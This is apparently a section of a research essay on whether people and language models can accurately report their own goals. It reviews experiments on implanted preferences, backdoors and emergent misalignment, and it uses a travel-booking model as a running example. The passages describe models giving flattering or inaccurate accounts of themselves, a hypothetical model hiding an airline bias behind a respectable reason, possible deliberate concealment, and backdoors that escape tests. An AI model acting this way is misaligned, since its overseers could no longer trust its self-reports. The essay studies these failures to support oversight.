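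The participants' preferences had not changed either when the experimenter handed them the wrong photograph. They had a false record of what they wanted, and most accepted it. But Johansson later found that people's later preferences follow the choice they believe they made, which suggests that a false record can cause a real change. Suppose a participant prefers the blonde woman, receives the photograph of the dark-haired one and explains why she likes dark hair. Her explanation is false when she gives it. If she then comes to prefer the dark-haired woman, her report of her preference becomes accurate, and she has no reason to think that anything has changed.

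### Predicting change

Researchers can also ask people whether their goals will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 and concluded that people of all ages expect to change much less than they will. One of their studies is about values, which are closer to goals than beliefs about spanking are. In it, 2,717 adults rated the importance of ten values, such as success, security and pleasure. Half then rated them as they would have ten years earlier, and the other half as they expected to in ten years.

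The researchers measured change as the average difference between the two sets of ratings, ignoring its direction. They then compared predictions and reports about the same decade of life, such as how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 and how much 40-year-olds said they had changed since 30. At every stage of life, people predicted less change than those ten years older reported. The gap narrowed with age but was still clear among people over 50. It was wider for values (standardised coefficient 0.46) than for personality (0.14) or for tastes in things like food and music (0.19).

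In another study, researchers split 170 people into two groups. They asked one group how much they would pay today to see their current favourite band in ten years, and the other how much they would pay to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago play in the coming week. People offered too much for the future concert, apparently because they expected their taste to last.

### Objections to the end-of-history illusion

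The study's obvious weakness is that it didn't follow anyone for ten years. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, complained that the study relied on people's memories of how they used to be. If 40-year-olds exaggerate how much they have changed, the 30-year-olds' predictions could be correct.

Quoidbach and colleagues tried to check this for personality. They used data on 3,808 Americans who had completed a personality questionnaire twice, about ten years apart. The two sets of answers agreed at 0.52, where 1 means perfect agreement. In the researchers' own study, people's present personality agreed with their recalled one at 0.51 and with their predicted one at 0.65. People therefore seemed to remember about the right amount of change and to predict too little.

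However, accidental differences in people's answers weaken this comparison. Someone who fills in a questionnaire twice, ten years apart, will give slightly different answers even if she hasn't changed, because of her mood or how she reads the questions. Someone who rates her present and future self in one sitting will bring the same mood and reading to both. Suppose these accidental differences alone would reduce agreement to 0.8. The agreement between people's real personalities ten years apart would then be roughly 0.52 / 0.8 = 0.65, which matches what they predicted. The true correction might be smaller, and predictions have errors of their own, but a correction of this size could remove the whole effect for personality. The researchers made no such comparison for values.

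In the memory experiments, by contrast, people remembered their old views as more similar to their present ones than they really were. If 40-year-olds do the same with their values, they have changed even more than they say, and the 30-year-olds' predictions are even less accurate than they seem. But Ross's theory allows for people to overestimate past change as well as underestimate it, and they may well assume that an opinion lasts for a term while a person changes a great deal in ten years. Only a study that asks people for predictions and measures the same people a decade later could settle this.

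To reduce reliance on memory, Quoidbach and colleagues asked 7,130 people about simple facts, including their best friend's name and their favourite food, music, hobby and type of holiday. Half said whether each had been the same ten years earlier, and the other half predicted whether it would be the same in ten years. Again, people predicted fewer changes than older people reported. Few people forget that they used to have a different best friend, so faulty memory is less likely to explain this difference.

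Berreby describes a different objection to that study, made by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. A person can expect to change without being able to say what will change. Suppose Maya thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she will keep each of her five favourites. If she has to answer "same" or "different" for each, "same" is the better guess every time, so she predicts no changes. But she expects 5 × 0.4 = 2 of them to change, and she puts the chance of all five staying the same at only 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. If her estimates are right, the comparison will seem to show an illusion even though she hasn't made a mistake.

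The values study has the same problem. Someone who thinks success could become either more or less important to her will sensibly give her present rating as her prediction, and the researchers will record that she expects no change.

Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had "changed as a person" over the last ten years and would change over the next ten. People still predicted less change than those ten years older reported. This question avoids Ellenberg's problem, because anyone who expects to change in some unknown way can say so. But it brings back the problem of memory, because nobody can check how much someone has changed "as a person". The illusion is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and the figures for particular values and tastes are likely to exaggerate it.

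### Asking twice instead of asking about change

A person can report her present goal correctly even if she never noticed that it changed. The students who changed their minds about spanking could say what they now believed, but misreported what they had believed before. Hanna could likewise correctly say that she wants to teach while mistakenly believing that she always has.

People should therefore find it easier to report a present goal than a change in one. To report a present goal, Hanna needs access only to her current state. To report a change, she also needs a memory that isn't based on that state. If she infers what she wanted in September from what she wants in March, she will find no difference, however much she has changed. Predicting a change is harder still, because she would have to foresee experiences she hasn't had. Researchers have not tested all three abilities in the same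 people, so the evidence supports this order of difficulty better than it supports any estimate of how large the gaps are.

The tutor would do better to ask Hanna what she wants in September, ask again in March, and compare the answers himself. He should get her new answer before showing her the old one, or she might adjust the new one to match. He also has to keep accurate notes, because if he writes down the wrong career in September and reads it back to her, she may well explain why she chose it.

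## Which human limits should carry over to AI systems

Language models learned to talk about goals from text that people wrote, so we might expect them to make the same mistakes about their own goals as people do. The argument runs:

1. People misreport their goals under conditions that psychologists can identify.
2. Those errors have certain causes, such as reliance on shared theories about why people act.
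3. Language models share the causes.
4. Therefore, language models will misreport their goals in similar ways.

Suppose a travel company trains a model to recommend flights. The training examples happen to favour one airline, Northair, and the model learns to recommend it even when a rival is cheaper and faster. When a customer asks about its goal, the model says it looks for the best balance of price and convenience. The analogy with humans predicts this answer, because a human travel agent with the same habit would probably give it too.

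### What the human evidence supports

People know fairly well what they weigh when they choose between homes. They make more errors when an influence doesn't look like a reason, when the truth would embarrass them, or when they are asked about the past. Most of the evidence concerns single choices and opinions, so applying it to final goals is doubtful even for humans.

The errors are better established than their causes. Shared theories are only one possible explanation. The people who missed a swapped photograph, for example, may have trusted the experimenter. If an error comes from something specific to human social life, we have little reason to expect it in an AI system.

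The conclusion could also fail if models can correct these errors in some way that people can't. But a model that shares none of the human causes of error could still be wrong about its goals for other reasons. People's accuracy about homes is likewise grounds for optimism about models only if models share whatever makes people accurate.

### Two theories of self-knowledge

In his 2011 book *The Opacity of Mind*, Peter Carruthers argues that people interpret themselves with the same ability they use to interpret others. They have extra evidence about themselves, such as inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings, but they still have to work out what it means. They do this so quickly that it feels like looking inward. On this view, people confabulate when the evidence misleads them, and a confabulated explanation feels the same to them as an accurate one.

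By contrast, the monitoring mechanism that Nichols and Stich propose copies a stored desire into a belief about that desire. It does not reveal which desire caused an action. To explain their own actions, people rely on theories, as they do when explaining the actions of strangers. Nichols and Stich can therefore accept that shoppers were wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings, and still hold that each shopper knew which pair she wanted. They also argued that some autistic people have trouble reading other people's minds but can report their own thoughts, which would be odd if both tasks used the same ability. Carruthers disputes that these autistic people's self-knowledge is intact.

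If Carruthers is right, a model can learn about its goals by applying general knowledge about minds to the available evidence. It has plenty of that knowledge, mostly about people, but perhaps little evidence beyond its own words. After twenty recommendations, the travel model might detect that nineteen were for Northair, but another model would detect this just as easily from the same transcript.

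If Nichols and Stich are right, being good at interpreting people doesn't give a model access to its own goals. It would need a monitoring mechanism, which learning to predict text may never produce. That mechanism would have to copy a stored desire, but a preference for Northair might not be stored in any one place in the network. A model with such a mechanism, however, could report its preference before it had recommended any flights.

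Both theories suggest that models will be poor at explaining why they made a choice. They differ on whether a model can report the goal itself, which is what the travel company most wants to know. Some models may fall between the two predictions. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that two large models could sometimes detect that researchers had inserted a concept into their internal activity, but often misidentified it, most commonly as "apple".

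### Causes that people and models share

The table compares people and models on the points that matter most to the analogy.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Theories about why agents act | Come from other people and describe people | Come from human text and mostly describe people |
| Pressure on self-descriptions | Self-image and other people's approval | Scores during training |
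| Record of past goals and choices | Partial, and biased towards the present | None from training unless developers supply it |
| Private evidence | Feelings, images and inner speech | Possibly internal activity |
| Known goals to check reports against | Researchers must infer them | Researchers can implant them |
| Repeating a choice | The person remembers the first time | Researchers can rerun it with one detail changed |
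| Access to internals | Limited and indirect | Developers can record every value, though they may not understand it |

Human text gives models ready-made explanations. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. People also borrow explanations from their culture, but those explanations describe people. For example, a shopper who wrongly says she chose her stockings for their knit is still naming something shoppers care about.

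A reader who commented on the online essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* called learning to imitate introspective people "training in acting", but conceded that if a model's processes were close enough to ours, the easiest way to imitate introspection might be to introspect. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, give another reason why ordinary training might help models introspect. Models increasingly learn from text written by similar models, and a model that could work out what it would say itself would predict that text better.

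Later training also rewards some self-descriptions over others. Perez and Long point out that developers may reward a model for matching their own beliefs about AI, and that users of a romantic chatbot may reward it for claiming emotions. The people who score the travel model's answers will probably prefer "I look for the best flight for you" to "I tend to recommend Northair", whichever is true. The effect resembles self-image bias but may be more uniform. That bias appeared mainly in people who fell short of their own standards, whereas this training can lead models to give the same answer whether their goals are good or bad.

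A more capable system might also give a false report because doing so helps it achieve something. That would be concealment, whereas a model that merely repeats a rewarded phrase may have no other belief about its goal. Rewards can also make a report true. Perez and Long note that if developers reward a model both for reporting a preference and for being truthful, only a model that has the preference can satisfy both demands. Training could then create the preference, much as Hanna's answer to her tutor may have settled what she wanted.

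Finally, the travel model has no memory of the training examples that favoured Northair, and it does not normally see its conversations with other customers. People see more of their own behaviour than anyone else does, but the company may have a million of the model's recommendations on file, while the model has only one conversation. A model that relies on self-inference should therefore know less about its habits than its developers do. Missing memories matter less if the model can introspect, because it can report a present goal without knowing where that goal came from.

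Comșa and Shanahan observe that any model could receive another model's conversation and continue it as if it had taken part. The model would then be in a similar position to the people who were handed the wrong photograph, except that they had a memory they could have checked.

### How much access counts as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan nonetheless think that models can introspect in a modest sense. On their "lightweight" account, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. The story about reading the poem aloud fails this test. Their positive example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. They asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth"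 and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about "relentless hordes" that stampeded "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high". The temperature helped cause the answer by shaping the sentence the model was judging, although the model was not always right.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this standard is too easy to meet. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If the man then correctly reports a fever, the fever has caused his report, but he has only read an instrument that anyone could read. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The travel model fails this test if it finds its bias by rereading its recommendations, but passes if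 it can directly report a bias that outsiders could find only through a computationally intensive search of its internals.

Song and colleagues repeated the elephant task with four newer models. They asked for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and varied the temperature from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The researchers also had other models judge the same sentences. Models judged their own sentences no more accurately than other models did, and neither did better than chance.

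This is good evidence that the original answers came from the style of the sentence. It is weaker evidence about goals, because temperature is an unusual thing to ask a model to detect. The software applies temperature after the network has scored the possible next words, so the network may contain no trace of it until a word comes back as input. A preference for Northair, by contrast, has to affect the scores themselves.

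The stricter definition is also more useful for oversight. It requires a self-report to contain information that the overseer could not have found as easily herself. It doesn't require direct access, so someone who agrees with Carruthers could accept that people introspect whenever their private feelings give them an advantage over observers.

Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, makes three further objections to the lightweight account. She argues that introspection needs a subject who persists over time, and that a stored chat history does not provide one. She also argues that a person who introspects her hunger can't wonder whether the hunger is someone else's, while a model that judges a sentence by its style could be judging another system's sentence. Her last objection is that monitoring and reporting internal states is too common to count as introspection, since a smart heating system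 does both when it tracks each room's temperature and sends it to the owner's phone.

An overseer can set aside the objections about a persistent subject and about heating systems, because a heating system's report is useful whether or not it counts as introspection. Mistaken identity is a practical problem, though, because a model that says "I" may be describing AI assistants in general.

### Where machines have the advantage

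Because researchers can implant goals in a model, the travel company could train one copy to favour Northair and another to favour a rival, then check whether their self-reports differ. If both copies report that their only goals are price and convenience, the reports don't show which airline each copy was trained to favour.

Researchers can also rerun a model's choice exactly if they fix the random elements. If a model had named Tide, as the students did, a researcher could remove the word pair, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the answer changed. This would show how the cue affected a single answer, so the researcher could check the model's explanation of that answer instead of comparing group averages.

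Developers can train a model to be accurate about itself. Perez and Long proposed this to learn whether AI systems have experiences or desires that matter morally, but the method applies equally to oversight. They accept that present self-reports are uninformative, since a model will produce "I want a glass of water" simply because people do. They would train models on questions about themselves that researchers can check, such as how often they will answer questions on a topic correctly, or which part of a prompt most influenced an answer. Researchers would hold back whole categories of question from training to test whether the skill extends to them. They hope the skill would then extend to questions about desires, whose answers nobody can check.

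They suggest training a control model on similar questions that are not about itself, to test whether the training has taught introspection or only better general knowledge. The main model might learn to answer "How accurate are you on school mathematics problems?" while the control learns how accurate people are on average. Suppose the main model then reports a preference for short tasks in 60 per cent of its answers and the control in 30 per cent. The ratio of 2 would estimate how much introspective evidence has shifted the answer, as long as the two sets of training questions are otherwise alike.

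Perez and Long also recommend checking whether reports stay the same when researchers reword the question, retrain the model with small variations or show it contrary arguments. They reason that an essay denying that pain exists will not change the mind of someone in pain. These checks are better at exposing bad reports than at confirming good ones, because a model may repeat a learned script just as firmly.

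Their proposal depends on models generalising far, from questions researchers can check to questions they cannot, and they say they are not confident that it will work. The training could change the preferences that researchers want to measure. It could also teach a model enough about its own training to exploit weaknesses in it, so they advise leaving out questions such as which dangerous behaviours the training fails to discourage. Models need to generalise less when the goals are implanted, because researchers can train a model to report some goals and test it on others they also know.

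Developers can also inspect a model's internals. If the travel model denies any preference between airlines, they can look for internal activity that tracks the name Northair and raises the score of its flights. Perez and Long expected such methods to be more useful at first for discrediting reports than for confirming them. Developers can easily dismiss a report if they find that it depends on science fiction in the training text, but to confirm one they need to know what the goal looks like inside the network.

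### Could models become better introspectors than people?

In *Introspective Machines*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that language models may genuinely introspect and could become more reliable at it than people. They reject five objections: that training text offers no direct route to self-knowledge, that a model's knowledge is static while mental states change, that reinforcement learning distorts self-reports, that models themselves deny having inner experience, and that models mimic language without understanding it.

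The appeal to models' denials fails because a model's denials are no more trustworthy than its claims. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually answered, falsely, that it had no such setting. The objection about static knowledge is also weak. A model's parameters stay fixed during use, but its internal activity changes with every word, and a fixed mechanism can track a changing state, as a bathroom scale does.

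The point about training text is harder to dismiss. A child also learns the word "hungry" from other people, but her parents know when she last ate and can correct her when she misuses the word. Ordinary text prediction gives a model no such correction, so accurate self-description is less likely without special training, though still possible.

Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT not only understands but is a complete cognitive agent. An overseer doesn't need to settle that dispute, because a system's reports can be useful even if it doesn't understand them, as a smoke alarm's are.

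The objection about reinforcement learning is the most serious one for oversight, because even a model with perfect access to its goals may give whatever answer training rewarded. To rely on its reports, an overseer would need evidence about the model's incentives as well as its abilities.

Cappelen and Dever are optimistic because models' processing power and skill at finding patterns could give them better theories of mind than people have. Better theories should improve a model's inferences about itself, and it might well notice a bias that a human travel agent would miss in herself. But a second model with the same theories and the same transcript should notice the bias too, and it has not been rewarded for flattering the first model. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to use models as observers than to trust their reports about themselves. It would support self-report only if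 a model also had evidence about itself that the observer lacked.

### What the analogy predicts

If human limits carry over, experiments on language models should find the following:

- **Unrecognised influences:** When an irrelevant cue, such as the order of the options, changes a model's answer, the model will usually leave it out of its explanation and name a respectable reason.
- **Expected goals:** Models will report implanted goals less accurately when those goals differ from what people expect an AI assistant to want, or when training has rewarded a different self-description.
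- **Outside observers:** If models only interpret themselves, another equally capable model with the same evidence will describe their goals just as well. If they have a monitoring mechanism, they will do better than the observer, even before they have made any relevant choices.
- **Changed goals:** After training changes a model's preference, the model will report the new preference more accurately than the fact that it changed, and will tend to describe the new one as the one it always had.
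- **False records:** If researchers replace a model's earlier answer with one it did not give, the model will often defend the replacement as its own.

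## How accurately language models describe goals they were trained to have

To test these predictions, researchers need models whose goals they already know, so they implant the goals themselves. The travel company could do this in four steps:

1. Write several thousand examples of an assistant choosing between flights. Northair wins more often than its prices and speed justify, but no example mentions a preference for it.
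2. Fine-tune a model on the examples, give it new pairs of flights, and fit weights to its choices. The weights show what the model learned.
3. Start a new conversation that contains no earlier choices, and ask the model how much the airline matters to its recommendations.
4. Compare the answer with the fitted weights, then put the same question to a copy that never saw the examples.

Starting a new conversation prevents the model from inferring its preference from its earlier choices. The untrained copy's answers show how accurate a guess would be. If both models' answers state a slight preference for Northair, the trained model's correct answer is weak evidence that it can report what it learned.

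### Risky bets and insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues used this method in *Tell Me About Yourself* (January 2025). They fine-tuned models on choices in which the assistant always took the riskier option, but the training data never labelled that option as risky. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), one of these models answered "Risk-seeking" when asked to describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model that Betley and colleagues had trained on code with security flaws could state "The code I write is insecure".

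In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments on Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, whose parameters anyone can download. They also repeated a word game from the original paper, in which the model tries to get the user to say a particular word without saying it or revealing its aim. The table shows how often the models' answers matched their training.

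| What the model learned to do | One of the questions | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Take risky bets | "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" | 100% |
| Write insecure code | "Do you write secure or insecure code?" | 82% |
| Get the user to say "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72% |
| Get the user to say "spring" | The same kind of question | 68% |

The scores in the first two rows are less impressive than they look, because those questions had two options and a model that guesses would get half of them right. Of these tasks, the word game is the most like having a goal, because the model is trying to make something happen. It also has the lowest scores, but that may be because its questions were harder. One asked for the title of a film containing the secret word.

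Bozoukov and colleagues isolated the internal change that made a model call itself a risk-taker, and applied it while asking about code. Only about 20 per cent of the answers then described the code as insecure, so the models had not simply learned to say unflattering things about themselves.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B on risky or safe choices mostly added one fixed vector, a list of numbers, to the model's internal activity, whatever text it was reading. When they trained only such a vector and left the rest of the network unchanged, the model still described its attitude to risk correctly. For the safe version, the words most closely linked to the vector included "cautious" and "lowering". They suggest that the model already represented risk and caution, and that the vector pushes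 it towards one of them in whatever it does.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes this as a sign that models partly introspect on their tendencies. But a constant push towards "risk" might make the word more likely in any answer, including answers about other people. Researchers could check by asking the same model what a typical pensioner prefers. If the answer is again "risk", the model's answer about itself is not self-knowledge.

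The models did worse when the preference was conditional. Betley and colleagues trained models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and tested whether the models could report having this kind of conditional behavior, known as a backdoor. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce their result. Their model behaved correctly in nearly all new examples, with and without the trigger, but its answers about the backdoor were less accurate than the original model's. Backdoors are a particular concern for overseers because a model with one may behave well in every test that leaves out the trigger.

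### Reporting exact weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models for numbers, which are harder to guess. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight from −100 to 100. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so a model could not use common sense to guess which he preferred.

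Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models how heavily the character weighted each attribute. Each model then made 50 new choices per character, and the researchers estimated its weights from those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model to imagine choosing as that character and report only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They averaged ten such reports.

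Next, the researchers trained the models to report the weights accurately. They showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The table gives the correlations.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted weights and weights fitted to choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Original model's reports and fitted weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
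| Fine-tuned model's reports and fitted weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports were almost useless, so the fine-tuned models were not relying on general knowledge about flats. But the fine-tuned models' reports need not have been precise. Suppose a model knew only whether each attribute counted for or against an option, and always reported 50 or −50. If the true weights were spread evenly from −100 to 100, its reports would correlate with them at 0.87. The correlation would still be 0.75 if the model got the direction right for only 93 per cent of the attributes, and 0.54 if it got the direction right for only 81 per cent.

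The models were also reporting the preferences of characters. A model that says Macbeth cares about ceilings may know this the way an actor knows a part. The travel company would want to know what its model favours when it isn't playing a character. These experiments help answer that question only if a model uses the same abilities to report a character's preferences as it does to report its own.

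### How the models compare with people

Plunkett and colleagues point out that the models' scores of 0.74 and 0.75 are close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. But the models reached those scores only after being trained on 50 sets of correct answers, and the people received no such training. Before this training, the models scored 0.50 and 0.54, which is closer to people's 0.57 for films.

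The two studies also differed in ways that make any comparison rough. People reported their own preferences on nine attributes and could remember the hundred choices they had just made, while the models had no choices to look back on. The figure for people is the average of separate correlations for each person, whereas the figure for models comes from pooling the weights of all 100 characters. Plunkett and colleagues did not include observers, so their experiment cannot show whether a model reports its weights better than another model that had studied its choices could.

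### Behaviour changes before the reports do

In October 2026, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau repeated the experiment on five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and two sizes of the newer Gemma 4 (*Identifying Introspection From the Inside*). All five Qwen3 models learned to choose according to the implanted weights, with correlations of about 0.9, but only the largest showed signs of being able to report those weights. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models were *negatively* correlated with their choices, and the researchers could not explain why. Of the two Gemma 4 models, only the 31-billion-parameter model reported accurately.

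Training the largest Qwen3 model for longer improved its reports much more than its choices. After 1,000 training steps, the model acted on preferences it could not describe well. Its choices matched the implanted weights at 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example had asked for a report. The gap was smaller when the model reasoned before answering, but only one training run was tested this way.

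The researchers also found a possible cause. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and during training the preferences seemed to move into earlier ones. The researchers suspected that the parts of the network that produce descriptions could use a preference only if it was stored early enough. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which had failed to report its preferences. Its reports became markedly more accurate. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers controlled where the model could store its preferences.

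### Preferences nobody implanted

Overseers mostly need to know about goals that nobody implanted on purpose. Plunkett and colleagues therefore tested their models on 100 new characters whose preferences they had not trained, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. Training in accurate reporting raised the match between the models' reports and their choices from 0.46 and 0.40 to 0.71 and 0.70.

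Common sense could account for much of the accuracy before training. A model may pick the healthier cereal for Valjean and also say that health matters to him because both seem plausible. Common sense doesn't explain the improvement after training so easily, since the training used random weights. But the models may have learned to use the scale, for example by giving negative numbers to attributes they count against an option. Researchers could check this by training another copy on reports in the same format but with the weights shuffled between characters. If that copy improved as much, the original training had taught the models only how to answer the question, not what they preferred.

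*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) studied tendencies that newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had not been trained to have. It measured the models' behaviour in nine tests. One test recorded, for each school or university subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The models then predicted their own rates. When they predicted from a description of the situation, the correlation with their behaviour across the tests was 0.04, and the most advanced models did not do detectably better than smaller ones. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24.

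The models also described themselves too favourably. They estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those of AI agents in general. Training that rewards flattering self-descriptions could explain this.

These are rates of behaviour rather than goals, and a model could report a goal correctly without being able to predict how often it would act on it. But the results are a reason not to assume that the accuracy in Plunkett's experiments extends to the behaviour developers worry about.

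### Models made harmful and then retrained

Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example can make a model behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, used this effect to test whether models' descriptions of themselves change with their behavior. They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano) on either 800 wrong answers to quiz questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code.

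At each stage, the researchers measured harmfulness with 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. Each model answered every prompt ten times. Another copy of GPT-4.1 scored the answers, and only the most harmful answer to each prompt counted.

The models also rated themselves on six traits, such as whether they were good or evil. They gave a number, chose between two words, or answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for one of the traits. Average self-rated misalignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the harmful training and fell to 0.19 after retraining. Across 15 models, self-rated harmfulness and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

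That correlation is high partly because three of the 15 models were the originals, which scored near zero on both measures, and the other twelve came from them. Models that always described themselves as bad after bad training and good after good training would produce much the same pattern, even if their descriptions weren't based on their behaviour.

The retrained models provide a harder test, because their behaviour did not always recover. The table shows the averages over the three sizes.

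| Training material | Measured harm after bad training | Measured harm after retraining | Self-rated harm after bad training | Self-rated harm after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz answers | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Retraining cut the harmfulness score of the full model trained on quiz answers from 0.80 to 0.18. Excluding that model from the average implies that scores for the mini and nano versions fell only from about 0.67 to 0.56, yet they rated themselves as much less harmful. The score of the nano model trained on code rose slightly, from 0.21 to 0.23.

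The scoring may exaggerate this failure. A model that gives nine harmless answers and one harmful one gets a high harm score, but it could reasonably describe itself as mostly harmless. Still, an overseer who relied on the self-ratings would have concluded that retraining had worked on all three model sizes.

### A hostile manner or self-knowledge

Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that a model trained on harmful material may call itself misaligned as just another learned behaviour. An actor playing a villain will say "I am evil" if asked, without examining himself. Retraining would then give the model a kinder part, and its self-ratings would fall. They reply that the ratings follow measured harmfulness and reverse after retraining, but both results would also occur if the model had only switched parts.

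In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that the outcome depends on the training material. They fine-tuned six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different kind of bad example, then showed each copy descriptions of a harmless AI and a harmful one and asked which it resembled more. Harmful answers in the table are again the worst of ten.

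| Training material | Prompts with a harmful answer | Chose the harmful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, dangerous sports and bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models trained on security and legal advice were among the most harmful, yet they always identified with the harmless AI. When asked in other ways, they rated themselves as somewhat more misaligned than the original model. In another test, each model had to pick its own answer from a pair. The insecure-code model chose its own answer 97 per cent of the time when that answer was harmless, but 14 per cent when it was harmful. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same differences between training materials, but they were smaller.

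It seems likely that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour and its self-description separately, and that the training material determines whether both change. The security and legal models did not recognise their own behaviour, as they should have if models generally knew how they behaved. A hostile manner that spread to everything a model says would also have appeared in these models' self-descriptions. This explanation is compatible with Betley's result too, because a model may correctly say that its *code* is insecure without describing itself as harmful in general.

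To test directly whether models' ratings of their own harmfulness reflect their tone or the content of their advice, researchers could train one model to give sound medical advice contemptuously and another to give dangerous medical advice kindly. The ratings would reflect tone if the contemptuous model rated itself as more harmful, and content if the kind model did.

Plunkett's random weights largely avoid the problem of manner, since no particular tone goes with caring about ceiling height. They don't avoid a related problem, which Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call causal bypassing. Training might give a model a preference for risk and, separately, the stored fact "I am risk-seeking". The model's report would then be correct, but it would stay the same if the preference disappeared. Betley and colleagues had noted that their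 own results could have arisen this way. The small GPT-4.1 models may be an example, since their self-ratings improved much more than their behaviour.

The ideal test would be to remove the preference, change nothing else, and check whether the report disappears. Nobody can yet alter a network that precisely. As an approximation, Atkinson and colleagues compared 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same character's preferences from the same data and chose accordingly, but only one reported them accurately. They estimated how much each newly trained part of the network contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. Similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, which suggests that accurate reports tend to share a cause with the choices. However, the two groups' scores overlapped, so the measure cannot show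 whether any particular model's report depends on its preferences.

### Rating oneself and reporting a change

Each GPT-4.1 model rated itself as it was at the time, and the researchers compared the ratings, so no model had to report that it had changed. Hanna's tutor could similarly compare her answers from September and March.

One of Bozoukov and colleagues' questions comes closer to asking about a change. They told the model that they had fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and asked which way. But because they had told the model about the change, it only had to report its present preference, and a model that had always liked risk could give the same answer. A better test would compare two models that now take the same risks, one of which was cautious before training, by asking each whether training had changed its attitude to risk. No one has yet tested the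 prediction that models will describe a new preference as one they always had.

Developers may be able to train models to report how fine-tuning has changed them. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter, a small set of added parameters, on many artificial changes to a model, each labelled with a description. With the adapter attached, newly fine-tuned models could describe their own changes in two small demonstrations, one on hidden behaviours and one on newly learned facts. The result doesn't show that models can detect changes without the adapter, but an overseer could still use the descriptions.

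Training a model to describe itself can also change how it behaves. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their reports partly described their behaviour before training. People tend to make the opposite mistake, describing their past selves as too much like their present ones. Developers who train a model to report on itself therefore need to measure its behaviour again after training and score its reports against the new measurements.

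## Whether a model's self-report draws on its internal states

A correct report does not show how the model produced it. The travel company's model might output "I favour Northair" because whatever produces its recommendations also produced that sentence. The sentence could also be a guess based on training text about travel firms, many of which have a favoured airline.

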